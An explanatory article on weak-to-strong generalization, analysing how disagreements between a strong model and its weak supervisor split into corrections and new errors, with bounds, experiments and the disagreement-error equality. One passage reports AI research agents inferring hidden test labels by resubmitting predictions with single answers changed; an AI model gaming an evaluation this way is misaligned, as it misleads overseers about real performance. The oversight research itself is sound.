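# Using disagreement between a strong AI model and its weak supervisor to tell genuine corrections from new errors

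## What a disagreement can and cannot reveal

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine learning model (the student) learns from the answers of a less capable person or smaller model (the supervisor) and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. The supervisor's answers are called weak labels because they may be wrong. After training, the student and supervisor agree on most inputs. Where they differ, the student may have corrected the supervisor's mistake or made one of its own. It is difficult to tell which on tasks for which nobody has an answer key.

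Suppose a programmer reviews proposed changes to software and marks each patch "safe" or "flawed". She judges short patches well, but in long ones she misses some flaws and suspects others that aren't there. A developer trains a stronger model on a few thousand of her verdicts, and the model then calls some patches flawed that she had called safe. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI paper that named the phenomenon, were concerned with a harder case, in which a future model writes a million lines of complicated code and no human can reliably say whether it is safe to run. They studied this by analogy, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They could see that the stronger models usually beat their supervisors because they had the true answers for scoring, which the programmer does not have.

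### The two-by-two table

Suppose that every patch really is either safe or flawed. Each one then falls into one of four cells.

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | both right (they agree) | new error (they disagree) |
| **Supervisor wrong** | correction (they disagree) | shared error (they agree) |

The disagreement rate, D, is the share of inputs on which the two lists of answers differ. Computing it requires no true labels. Without them, however, comparing the lists cannot split D into corrections and new errors, or separate shared errors from the cases that both got right. Engineers who replace one version of a deployed model with another have the same problem and call D "churn". *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and Gupta, 2016) describes the changed predictions as wins and losses.

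Now write each cell as a share of all inputs. The supervisor's accuracy is the "both right" cell plus the new errors, since a new error is by definition a case that the supervisor had right. The student's accuracy is the "both right" cell plus the corrections. Subtracting one from the other removes the common cell:

student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = corrections − new errors

With only two possible answers, D = corrections + new errors. Let q, the correction share, be the fraction of disagreements that are corrections. Corrections are then qD and new errors (1 − q)D, so

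**student accuracy = supervisor accuracy + D(2q − 1)**

The student gains if q is above one half and loses if it is below. D limits how large the gain or loss can be.

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because a new diagnostic test can often be compared only with an older, fallible one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on reporting such studies gives an example with 220 subjects whose true conditions are known. The old test corresponds to the supervisor and the new one to the student. They disagree on 9 subjects, of which 8 are corrections and 1 is a new error. Both tests are wrong on another 7 subjects. The old test is right 205 times and the new one 212 times, and the difference of 7 equals the 8 corrections minus the 1 new error, as the identity requires. Without the true conditions, a reader would see 9 disagreements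 and 211 agreements, and could not tell that 7 of the agreements were shared errors.

Two-answer tasks are common in this field. Burns and colleagues converted all their language benchmarks to that form. Preference labels, which record which of two responses a judge likes better, have it too, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains its students on labels of this kind. With three or more answers a fifth cell appears: supervisor and student are both wrong, and differently. Such a case adds to D without changing either accuracy. The difference between the accuracies is still corrections minus new errors, but new errors no longer make up all the rest of D, and the identity gains a term:

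student accuracy = supervisor accuracy + D(2q − 1) + (share both wrong, differently)

The extra cell is not rare. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) lists 25 comparisons of two chatbot answers, in which a judge can prefer either answer or declare a tie. In three of them, the panel of the dataset's authors disagreed with GPT-4, and the human experts' vote matched neither verdict.

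### How far the disagreement rate narrows the answer

Suppose the programmer is right on 70% of patches and the model disagrees with her on 20%. These figures are consistent with any model accuracy from 50%, if every disagreement is a new error, to 90%, if every disagreement is a correction.

A higher disagreement rate brings in another constraint. Only 30% of her labels were wrong to begin with, so corrections cannot exceed 30% of all patches. At D = 40%, at least 10 points must therefore be new errors. That floor also holds with three or more answers, because corrections and cases where both are wrong must all come out of the same 30%. For two-answer tasks the whole range follows from the two accuracies and the size of the cells:

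| Disagreement rate D | Lowest student accuracy | Highest student accuracy | Least possible new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| 30% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

If the supervisor's accuracy is A and the disagreement rate is D, the student's accuracy lies between |A − D| and 1 − |1 − A − D|. Once D passes twice the supervisor's error rate, here 60%, the student must be less accurate than the supervisor. But if the supervisor is right at least half the time, no disagreement rate can prove that the student is better. A perfect student would disagree with this programmer on exactly 30% of patches, but a student that is right on only 40% of patches could have the same disagreement rate.

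We also can't infer much about two models' disagreements from their accuracies. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) considers two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. Their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 1%, where the better model corrects one percentage point of the other's errors and adds none, to 19%, where it corrects all ten points and adds nine of its own. The net gain is one point in both cases, but q falls from 100% to about 53%.

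All of this assumes that the supervisor's accuracy is known, but that figure may not be available, since someone has to have checked a sample of her work or of similar work with known answers. Without it, the disagreement rate D only sets a minimum for the combined error. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that D is at most the sum of the two error rates. A disagreement rate of 20% therefore means that the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, but not how much of that error is the supervisor's and how much is the model's. Zero disagreement doesn't show that either is accurate, since both can give the same wrong answers.

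Corrada-Emmanuel builds on this asymmetry. Two judges who disagree cannot both be perfect, but full agreement does not rule out any level of accuracy, even both judges always being wrong. He uses only the number of times each judge picked each verdict to compute which combinations of accuracies are arithmetically possible. For the 25 chatbot comparisons, whatever the correct answers are, at least one judge is at most 46% correct on at least one type of verdict. An alarm set at any higher threshold would have sounded, with no knowledge of the subject. The bound is sound but loose, because GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties when measured against the experts. The method can never detect a mistake that the judges share.

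### Two answer keys for the same answers

A small example shows that more answers of the same kind would not show who is right. The programmer and the model each judge ten patches as safe (S) or flawed (F). They disagree on patches 9 and 10.

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | S | S | F | S | F | S | S | F | S | F |
| Model | S | S | F | S | F | S | S | F | F | S |
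| Truth in world A | F | S | F | S | F | S | S | F | F | S |
| Truth in world B | F | F | S | S | F | S | S | F | S | F |

In world A both disagreements are corrections, so q = 1 and the model gets nine patches right. In world B both are new errors, so q = 0 and the model gets five right. The programmer scores seven out of ten and half of the patches are flawed in both worlds, so neither her accuracy nor the true proportion of flaws can distinguish them. The worlds differ in the number of shared errors, which is one in world A and three in world B. The model either corrects or repeats each of her three mistakes, so one fewer correction means one more shared error. Once D and the supervisor's accuracy are fixed, estimating q is therefore the same problem as estimating the number of shared errors.

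Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a counterpart for tasks where the answer is a number and error is measured as the average squared distance from the truth. They construct two worlds with identical inputs, supervisors and students. Moving from a particular supervisor to its student increases the error by 1 in one world and reduces it by 3 in the other. Without true answers, no procedure can tell whether the error rose or fell more reliably than a coin flip in whichever world it does worse, even with unlimited inputs and any number of trained students. The theorem covers students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, not a language model whose weights all change in training. The supervisor's own error also differs between the two worlds, so the ten patches are a harder case in that respect. Li and Cai add that the missing information is small and that a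 limited number of true labels can supply it; in the two-answer table, it is the single number q.

### Supplying the missing number

Every method that judges a student by its disagreements with its supervisor gets q, or an equivalent, from an assumption or from some true labels. The assumption alone can determine the result, as two ways of analyzing the same observations show.

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derives the narrowest possible bounds on a new test's accuracy when the reference test's error rates are known. In one example, the reference is right for 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time, evenly across positive and negative results. The new test's true accuracy then lies between 80% and 100%, so it may be less or more accurate than the reference. Obradović then adds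 an assumption he calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", which is that when the reference errs, the new test is more likely than not to err in the same way. This is credible when both tests use swabs from the same spot, because a swab that picked up no virus will make both results wrong. If the assumption holds for both ill and healthy people, the range shrinks to between 80% and 90%, and the new test cannot be more accurate than the reference.

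In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) ask whether a model has become more accurate than the people who label its test data. They assume that on items the human reference gets wrong, the model picks the true answer more often than any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, this means that corrections outnumber shared errors, so the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the reference. Using this assumption and another about how the annotators' errors are related, they conclude that several language models were very probably more accurate than the average annotator.

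The programmer and her model agree on 80% of patches. The model's accuracy is at most 80% if shared errors are at least as common as corrections, and above 80% if corrections are more common. The verdicts on the patches are the same in both cases, so no one can tell from them which assumption to make. For a student trained on the supervisor's own labels, there are reasons for either assumption. Training rewards the student for reproducing the labels, including the mistakes, but what it learned earlier from other data may still lead it to the right answer.

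Some methods depend directly on the strong model's accuracy. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) decides when to pass work from a small model to a stronger one, based on how often the two disagree and how often the strong model disagrees with itself. It uses these signals in place of true answers, an approximation that improves as the strong model becomes more accurate. The method is therefore more useful when the strong model is already known to be good than when its accuracy is in doubt.

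Other approaches rely on the student's stated confidence. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. If the programmer's model is calibrated on her patches and its average confidence is 80%, then its accuracy is 80% and the identity gives q = 75%, so 15 of every 20 disagreements are corrections. But showing that the model is calibrated on these patches again requires true labels or an assumption.

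A value of q that was once correct may also become wrong under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to fit or check a method (in-distribution data) and the data on which the method is later used (out-of-distribution data). An example in the FDA's guidance quadruples the number of healthy people among the 220 subjects, while both tests behave as before within each group. Disagreement falls from 4.1% to 2.5% of subjects, and the correction share rises from 8 in 9 to 17 in 18. But Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students trained in the plain way often end up less accurate than their supervisors when the data change, which means that new errors outnumber corrections. Without some assumption about the change, we cannot know q for the new data from its value on the old data.

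### Rates and single cases

The programmer may want to know how accurate the model is overall, perhaps to decide whether its verdicts should replace hers. For that she needs a rate over many patches. Or she may have to decide whether to install a single patch that she judged safe and the model classified as flawed. An accurate rate may be of little help there, because she has to classify that particular case. Suppose the calibrated model gives every verdict with 80% confidence. She can work out that 15 of 20 disagreements are corrections, but she can't tell from the confidence scores which 15.

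A method can do well at classifying individual disagreements but badly at estimating the model's overall accuracy, or the reverse. With 15 corrections and 5 new errors, a method that labels every disagreement a correction is right in 15 of 20 cases, yet it puts the model's overall accuracy at 90% when it is really 80%. Another method might mistake five of the corrections for new errors and all five new errors for corrections. Because these mistakes cancel, it reports the correct total of 15 corrections and the correct accuracy, but misclassifies half of the disagreements.

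Expert review of individual cases does not always settle the answer either. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024) followed up ten multiple-choice questions on which the model had contradicted the official key. When asked to reconsider, the model switched to the key's answer on four. A panel of three experts reviewed the other six, unanimously upholding the key on three and disagreeing about the right answer on the rest.

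## How often students copy or correct their supervisors in experiments

Burns and colleagues had the true answers for scoring, so they could count corrections and new errors directly. For each task, they trained a small language model on true labels for one part of the data and had it label another part. The student then learned from those labels alone. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

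Twenty-two of the tasks were language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers also used chess puzzles, in which a model must find the best next move, and reward modeling, in which it predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred.

### Performance gap recovered

A gain of five percentage points means little if the student could have gained forty. Burns and colleagues therefore trained another copy of each strong model on true labels and used its accuracy as a ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered, is the fraction of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

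**performance gap recovered = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)**

The numerator equals corrections minus new errors, so a student that copies every answer scores zero, as does one that makes 15 corrections and 15 new errors in every hundred answers.

In one of their side experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right on 56.6% of test pictures. A student built on a much better network reached 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. It gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or 41.5% of the gap. A student built on a less capable network gained only 4.1 points but recovered 57.8% of its gap, because its ceiling was 63.7%. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different way of training the student's final layer, and the student built on the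 better network scored above 64.2%. Accuracy also rose with misfit, the student's measured distance from the weak labels after training.

On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they were far larger than their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, but recovery could exceed 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. Results were poorest in reward modeling, where students usually recovered about 10%, which is discouraging because developers use reward models to train chatbots on human judgments.

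### What agreement shows about shared errors

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, which is 1 minus the disagreement rate D. With plain training on weak labels, agreement was high for every task and model size, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. That excess proves that the student repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement is the "both right" cell plus the shared errors, and the supervisor's accuracy is the same cell plus the new errors, so

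**shared errors = agreement − supervisor accuracy + new errors**

The rate of new errors cannot be negative, so the rate of shared errors is at least the excess of agreement over the supervisor's accuracy. If the programmer is right on 70% of patches and her model agrees with her on 85%, then at least 15% of all patches are shared errors, which is half of her mistakes. This minimum can be calculated without knowing the model's accuracy, and it holds for any number of possible answers. If the model also makes new errors on 5% of patches, shared errors rise to 20%. The model would still be better than the programmer, because it would correct the remaining 10% and reach an accuracy of 75%.

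In all three settings, larger students agreed with their supervisors less. On the language tasks, agreement fell especially sharply on test inputs that the supervisor got wrong. With two possible answers, any supervisor mistake the student doesn't copy is a correction, so larger students corrected more mistakes. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to reproduce labels, including wrong ones. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least from limited data.

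### A loss that favors the student's own answers

Ordinary training penalizes the student for departing from the weak labels. To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own current answer:

**loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)**

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the student gives less probability to the target answer, and α sets the weight of the student's own answer. The method first rounds that answer to a definite yes or no. Adding the two terms is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the weak label and the rounded answer. Suppose the weak label gives a 30% probability that a patch is flawed, and the student gives 80%. The student's answer rounds to 100%, so with α = 0.75 the blended target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%. Training on the weak label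 alone would pull the student toward 30%, whereas the blended target keeps it near 80%.

The weight α starts at zero, so the weak labels dominate at first. It rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cutoff for rounding also moves, so that exactly half of the answers in each batch become "yes". This suits these datasets because the researchers had balanced them between the two answers, but it uses outside knowledge of how often the true answer is "yes".

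For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because they copied fewer of its mistakes. But the formula doesn't distinguish a correction from a confident new error, so the term reinforces both. It also slightly worsened results for smaller students and reduced accuracy on some datasets.

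In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. Student accuracy is the "both right" cell plus the corrections, and agreement is the same cell plus the shared errors, so agreement is lower exactly when corrections outnumber shared errors. Xu, Walder and Xu had to assume this inequality to certify a model as better than its human labelers, while Burns and colleagues could check it against true labels. Low agreement alone would not have shown that corrections outnumbered shared errors, since new errors lower agreement too.

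The open research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference; on four others, every model was nearly perfect. The confidence loss did better than the plain loss on 16 of the 21, but the improvement was not statistically significant on average. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, who also found little effect for models of roughly these sizes. EleutherAI also tried using disagreement to remove bad labels. It trained simple classifiers on the strong model's internal activations and dropped the 10% of training examples where a classifier disagreed most with the weak label. Students trained on the rest generally did worse than students trained on all the examples. The group concluded that even when a student generalizes as hoped, someone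 must verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### Overfitting to the supervisor

A model usually overfits by memorizing its training examples, but a student of a weak supervisor can also overfit by learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs. Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data, a plainly trained student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. Even with their limited data, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data.

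To measure how much performance was lost, they stopped training where accuracy on the true test labels was highest, which they call "cheating" because nobody could do it in practice. This raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling. On the language tasks, it added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with a legitimate stopping rule based on the student's agreement with held-out weak labels. Agreement with the supervisor is therefore a poor guide to when to stop, because it also rises when the student copies a mistake. The confidence loss reduced the problem. For the widest gaps between models, stopping by true labels gained about 15 points over stopping by weak labels under plain training, but only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

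Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found the same tendency in mathematics, using three series of language models and two benchmarks. Removing the wrong labels did not fully fix the problem, because it can also lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. Their method improves both the labels and the questions, and on some models it recovered the whole performance gap.

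In mathematical models of training, the correction share can change sharply over time. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with abundant data passes through an early phase in which it matches every correct training label and contradicts every wrong one. If training stops there, all its disagreements on the training data are corrections, so q = 1. In simulations of the same setting, further training often reduced accuracy on new data to the supervisor's level or below. In the paper's setting with less data, the student can improve without early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes students that train to completion in linear regression, and finds that the gain eventually disappears as the number of supervisor-labeled examples grows.

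A developer without true labels can't see when a student reaches this turning point. An estimate of the student's error rate on new inputs, or generalization error, would reveal it, but Burns and colleagues list getting one as an open question: "Can we reliably estimate generalization error at test time without any labels?"

### When the student departs from its supervisor correctly

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured corrections more directly. They made 12 pairs from four supervisors of one to three billion parameters and three students of seven to nine billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks with the confidence loss. They also trained each strong model on true labels. They divided the test cases into four groups by whether the supervisor and the model trained on true labels were each right.

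When the supervisor was wrong and the truth-trained model was right, 71.9% of the answers from the student trained on weak labels were corrections and 28.1% were shared errors. When the supervisor was right and the truth-trained model was wrong, 42.2% of the student's answers were right and 57.8% were new errors.

Goel and colleagues attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, meaning that the weak labels brought out knowledge the strong model already had. They attribute the 42.2% to knowledge the student gained from the supervisor, because the strong model had not reached those answers even when trained on true labels. Part of this figure may simply reflect variation between training runs. Two runs of the same model differ on some inputs, so a second run on true labels might also have got some of these cases right.

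| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training on the task | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student also used everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

The supervisor, which had been trained on the task, started out more accurate than the strong model, but the student ended up more accurate than both. It closed 3.3 points of the 7.1-point gap between the supervisor and the truth-trained model, or about 46%. Goel and colleagues argue that the real ceiling is higher, at 89.2%, because the supervisor answers some questions correctly that the truth-trained model gets wrong. Gains were larger on tasks where the supervisor and the untrained student made less similar mistakes.

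These averages also give a rough estimate of the correction share, q. If 89.2% is the share of cases that the supervisor or the truth-trained model got right, then the truth-trained model alone was right on 10.0% of cases, and the supervisor alone on 2.9%. The student's success rates in these two groups imply corrections on about 7.2% of all cases and new errors on about 1.7%, a net gain of 5.5 points. But the student's actual gain was 3.3 points, so it must have lost the other 2.2 points through new errors on cases that both other models got right. That makes at least 3.9 points of new errors against 7.2 points of corrections, so q is about 65%.

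The student may also have been right on some cases that the other two both got wrong. Each such correction would require one more new error to keep the net gain at 3.3 points, so q would be lower, though no lower than about 55%. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies averages taken over different tasks, but it suggests that at least a third of the disagreements were new errors, in experiments that succeeded on average.

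### Which mistakes a student inherits

A supervisor's accuracy does not determine how much its student will copy. Burns and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier that used a language model's internal features to answer science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its answers exactly and improved on them very little. A student trained on true labels that had been flipped at random to give the same error rate became much more accurate than its labels, because random flips have no pattern to learn. When the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce, the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to that of the supervisor without the flips.

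Burns and colleagues found the same dependence when they trained full language models. They created several equally accurate sets of labels with errors in different places, such as on the longest questions or on random ones, and the students' results varied widely. Students learned the errors on long questions especially quickly. In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's verdict, so that the student could easily copy it. The average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. They warn that human judgments may be similarly easy for future models to predict.

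Several theoretical papers explain the pattern in terms of which errors the student's features can express. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student copies errors that lie in the overlap between its internal representation and the supervisor's, so a smaller overlap means fewer copied mistakes. The paper also derives a measure that predicts trends in student performance without true labels for the task, though predicting a trend is easier than estimating a particular student's accuracy. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) studies linear regression and finds that the student copies the supervisor's error in full in the directions it has learned and suppresses the supervisor's noise in the others. But fitting a supervisor with blind spots can also force the student to discard information it could have learned.

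Li and Cai give an example of two worlds that differ only in whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest error. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both worlds, but the student's error is 3 in the world where it can't represent that error and 6 in the world where it can. The programmer's 30% error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of her mistakes the model will repeat. If she misjudges patches at random when she is tired, the model may correct most of those mistakes, but if she distrusts every long patch, it can easily learn to do the same.

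Such a habit is a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually goes along with the right answer but does not determine it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that acquire such habits because some group of cases was rare in their training data. When students fail to improve on these supervisors, Liu, Dong and Lei propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. In their tests, this consistently improved on plain training, without using information about which examples belonged to the rare group. Like the confidence loss, it relies on the student's confident answers being better than the weak labels.

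### Higher scores from automated research

Recent work has recovered much more of the gap, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a project at Anthropic in which a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, derived an answer from the strong model's internal activations and gave very little weight to training examples where that answer differed from the weak label, since one of the two had to be wrong.

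The agents had no direct access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting score. Some of them worked out labels by changing the answer to a single test question, submitting again, and seeing whether the gap recovered went up or down. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on new datasets. Both worked in mathematics, but only the best one worked in coding, where the strong model's untrained answers were much less accurate.

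The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak labels, and on the production data those preferences were too slight to correct many of them. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they only asked it to choose between two responses without reasoning first.

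## Estimating error from two training runs of the same model

Burns and colleagues left open whether anyone can estimate a model's error on new inputs without labels. For ordinary image classifiers trained on correct labels, a developer can often estimate this error by training the same model twice, running both copies on unlabeled inputs, and counting how often their answers differ. This disagreement rate is usually close to the test error, the share of new inputs that a single copy gets wrong.

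Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, reported the pattern for copies of a model trained on separate data. They drew two non-overlapping sets of examples from the same source, trained a classifier on each, and compared the two on test data. The pattern held for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes. It also held approximately for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks, and for classifiers that were often wrong.

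Arithmetic alone doesn't require this, since two classifiers that are each wrong on 20% of inputs can disagree on anything from 0% to 40%. For two-answer tasks and two runs with the same error rate,

**disagreement = 2 × (error of one run − errors that both runs share)**

Disagreement therefore equals error only if the second run repeats exactly half of the first run's mistakes.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement between runs matches error only on average. On some inputs the runs disagreed more often than they erred, and on others less often, but the differences canceled out. The method can therefore estimate the overall error rate well, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. These measurements also rule out one simple explanation for the match, that every run gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the hard ones. A random guess matches the truth as often as it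 matches another random guess, so disagreement would then equal error on every input.

### The same data with different random seeds

Training the second copy on separate data requires more labeled examples. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that both copies can learn from the same examples if they use different random seeds. The seed is the number that determines a network's starting weights or the order of the training data. Two such copies disagreed nearly as often as they erred, although the researchers had expected them to agree almost everywhere.

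They tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, while varying settings such as the network's width and learning rate. The error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when the copies were trained on separate data, so disagreement slightly overestimated it, and 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate when they shared the data. The averages below come from 100 networks per row, each trained on a reduced set of examples, which is why the errors are high.

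| Dataset | What differed between the copies | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data and starting weights | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Data only | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Starting weights only | 68.1% | 59.5% |
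| CIFAR-100 | Order of the data only | 67.9% | 58.8% |

When the two runs shared training data, their disagreement underestimated the networks' error by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100.

Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on kinds of pictures that they had not seen in training. The PACS dataset shows the same seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The researchers took networks already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, trained them further on one style, and tested them on the others. They judged that the match held approximately for nine of the twelve combinations. It failed for the last three in this table:

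| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

A developer who relied on disagreement in the last case would have expected the network to be 75% accurate on sketches, but it was only 28% accurate. Disagreement underestimated the true error in 11 of the 12 combinations.

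Students in weak-to-strong experiments are usually pretrained language models, and for these the disagreement rate can differ from the error rate even when the data doesn't change. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on each of several standard tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two runs disagreed on about 5% of questions, but each was wrong on about 15%. These figures imply that both runs gave the same wrong answer on about 12% of questions, so the second run repeated more than four-fifths of the first's mistakes. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, disagreement was 21% and error 32%. On two other tasks, MultiRC and COPA, disagreement was somewhat higher than error.

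One possible reason is that all five runs started from the same pretrained weights. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on PACS the pretrained networks often matched better than networks trained from scratch.

### Why calibration makes disagreement equal error

Jiang and colleagues explained the match by the calibration of an ensemble rather than of a single model. The ensemble here is a very large collection of training runs of the same model. It is calibrated if, when a share p of the runs gives a particular answer to an input, that answer is correct a fraction p of the time.

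Suppose 80% of runs classify a particular patch as flawed and 20% classify it as safe. The chance that two runs picked at random disagree is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, whether or not the patch is flawed. The chance that a single run is wrong is 0.20 if the patch is flawed and 0.80 if it is safe, so the disagreement rate does not equal the error rate in either case.

Disagreement and error can match only as averages over many patches. Suppose that for each of 100 patches, 80% of the runs label it flawed and 20% label it safe. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the patches are flawed and 20 are safe. The average error is then 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32, the same as the disagreement. But if the runs are overconfident and only 50 of the patches are flawed, the average error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.50. Disagreement is still 0.32 because the runs' labels haven't changed.

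The same reasoning works for any split. On patches that a share p of the runs calls flawed:

- Two runs disagree with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).
- Under calibration, a fraction p of the patches is flawed, and a run misjudges each of these with probability 1 − p. The other 1 − p are safe, and a run misjudges each of these with probability p. The error is therefore also p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

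Disagreement equals error within every such group of patches, so the two are also equal over all the patches combined. Jiang and colleagues call this the generalization disagreement equality. Calibration makes the truth behave like the answer of one more randomly chosen run, so a run differs from the truth as often as it differs from another run.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof for any number of answers. Pick an input at random and define two quantities:

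- S is the share of runs that give the true answer.
- T is the share of runs that give the same answer as one randomly chosen run.

The average of S is the expected accuracy of a run, and the average of T is the expected agreement between two runs. The form of calibration that Jiang and colleagues use holds exactly when S and T have the same distribution. Their averages are then equal, so expected accuracy equals expected agreement, and expected error equals expected disagreement.

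When calibration is imperfect, the same setup limits how far apart the two rates can be. The calibration error adds up the differences between how often S and T take each value s:

**calibration error = Σ |P(S = s) − P(T = s)|**

The gap between error and disagreement is the gap between the two averages:

**|error − disagreement| = |Σ s × (P(S = s) − P(T = s))| ≤ calibration error**

The inequality holds because s is a share and can't exceed 1. In the overconfident example, S is 0.8 for half the patches and 0.2 for the other half, while T is 0.8 with probability 80% and 0.2 with probability 20%. The calibration error is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the actual gap is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18.

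The bound was also loose in the experiments. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, the calibration error was about 0.10, while the gap between disagreement and error was 0.03. For networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, the calibration error was 1.07, which is useless as a bound because two rates can never differ by more than 1.

Calibration is sufficient for the equality but not necessary, because opposite miscalibrations can cancel. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which 10% of runs choose the first of two answers on half of the inputs, and 20% choose it on the other half. Average disagreement is 25%. If the first answer is correct for 25% of the first half and none of the second, the average error is also 25%, though the ensemble is miscalibrated on both halves. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*,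 Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) construct natural data distributions that break the equality.

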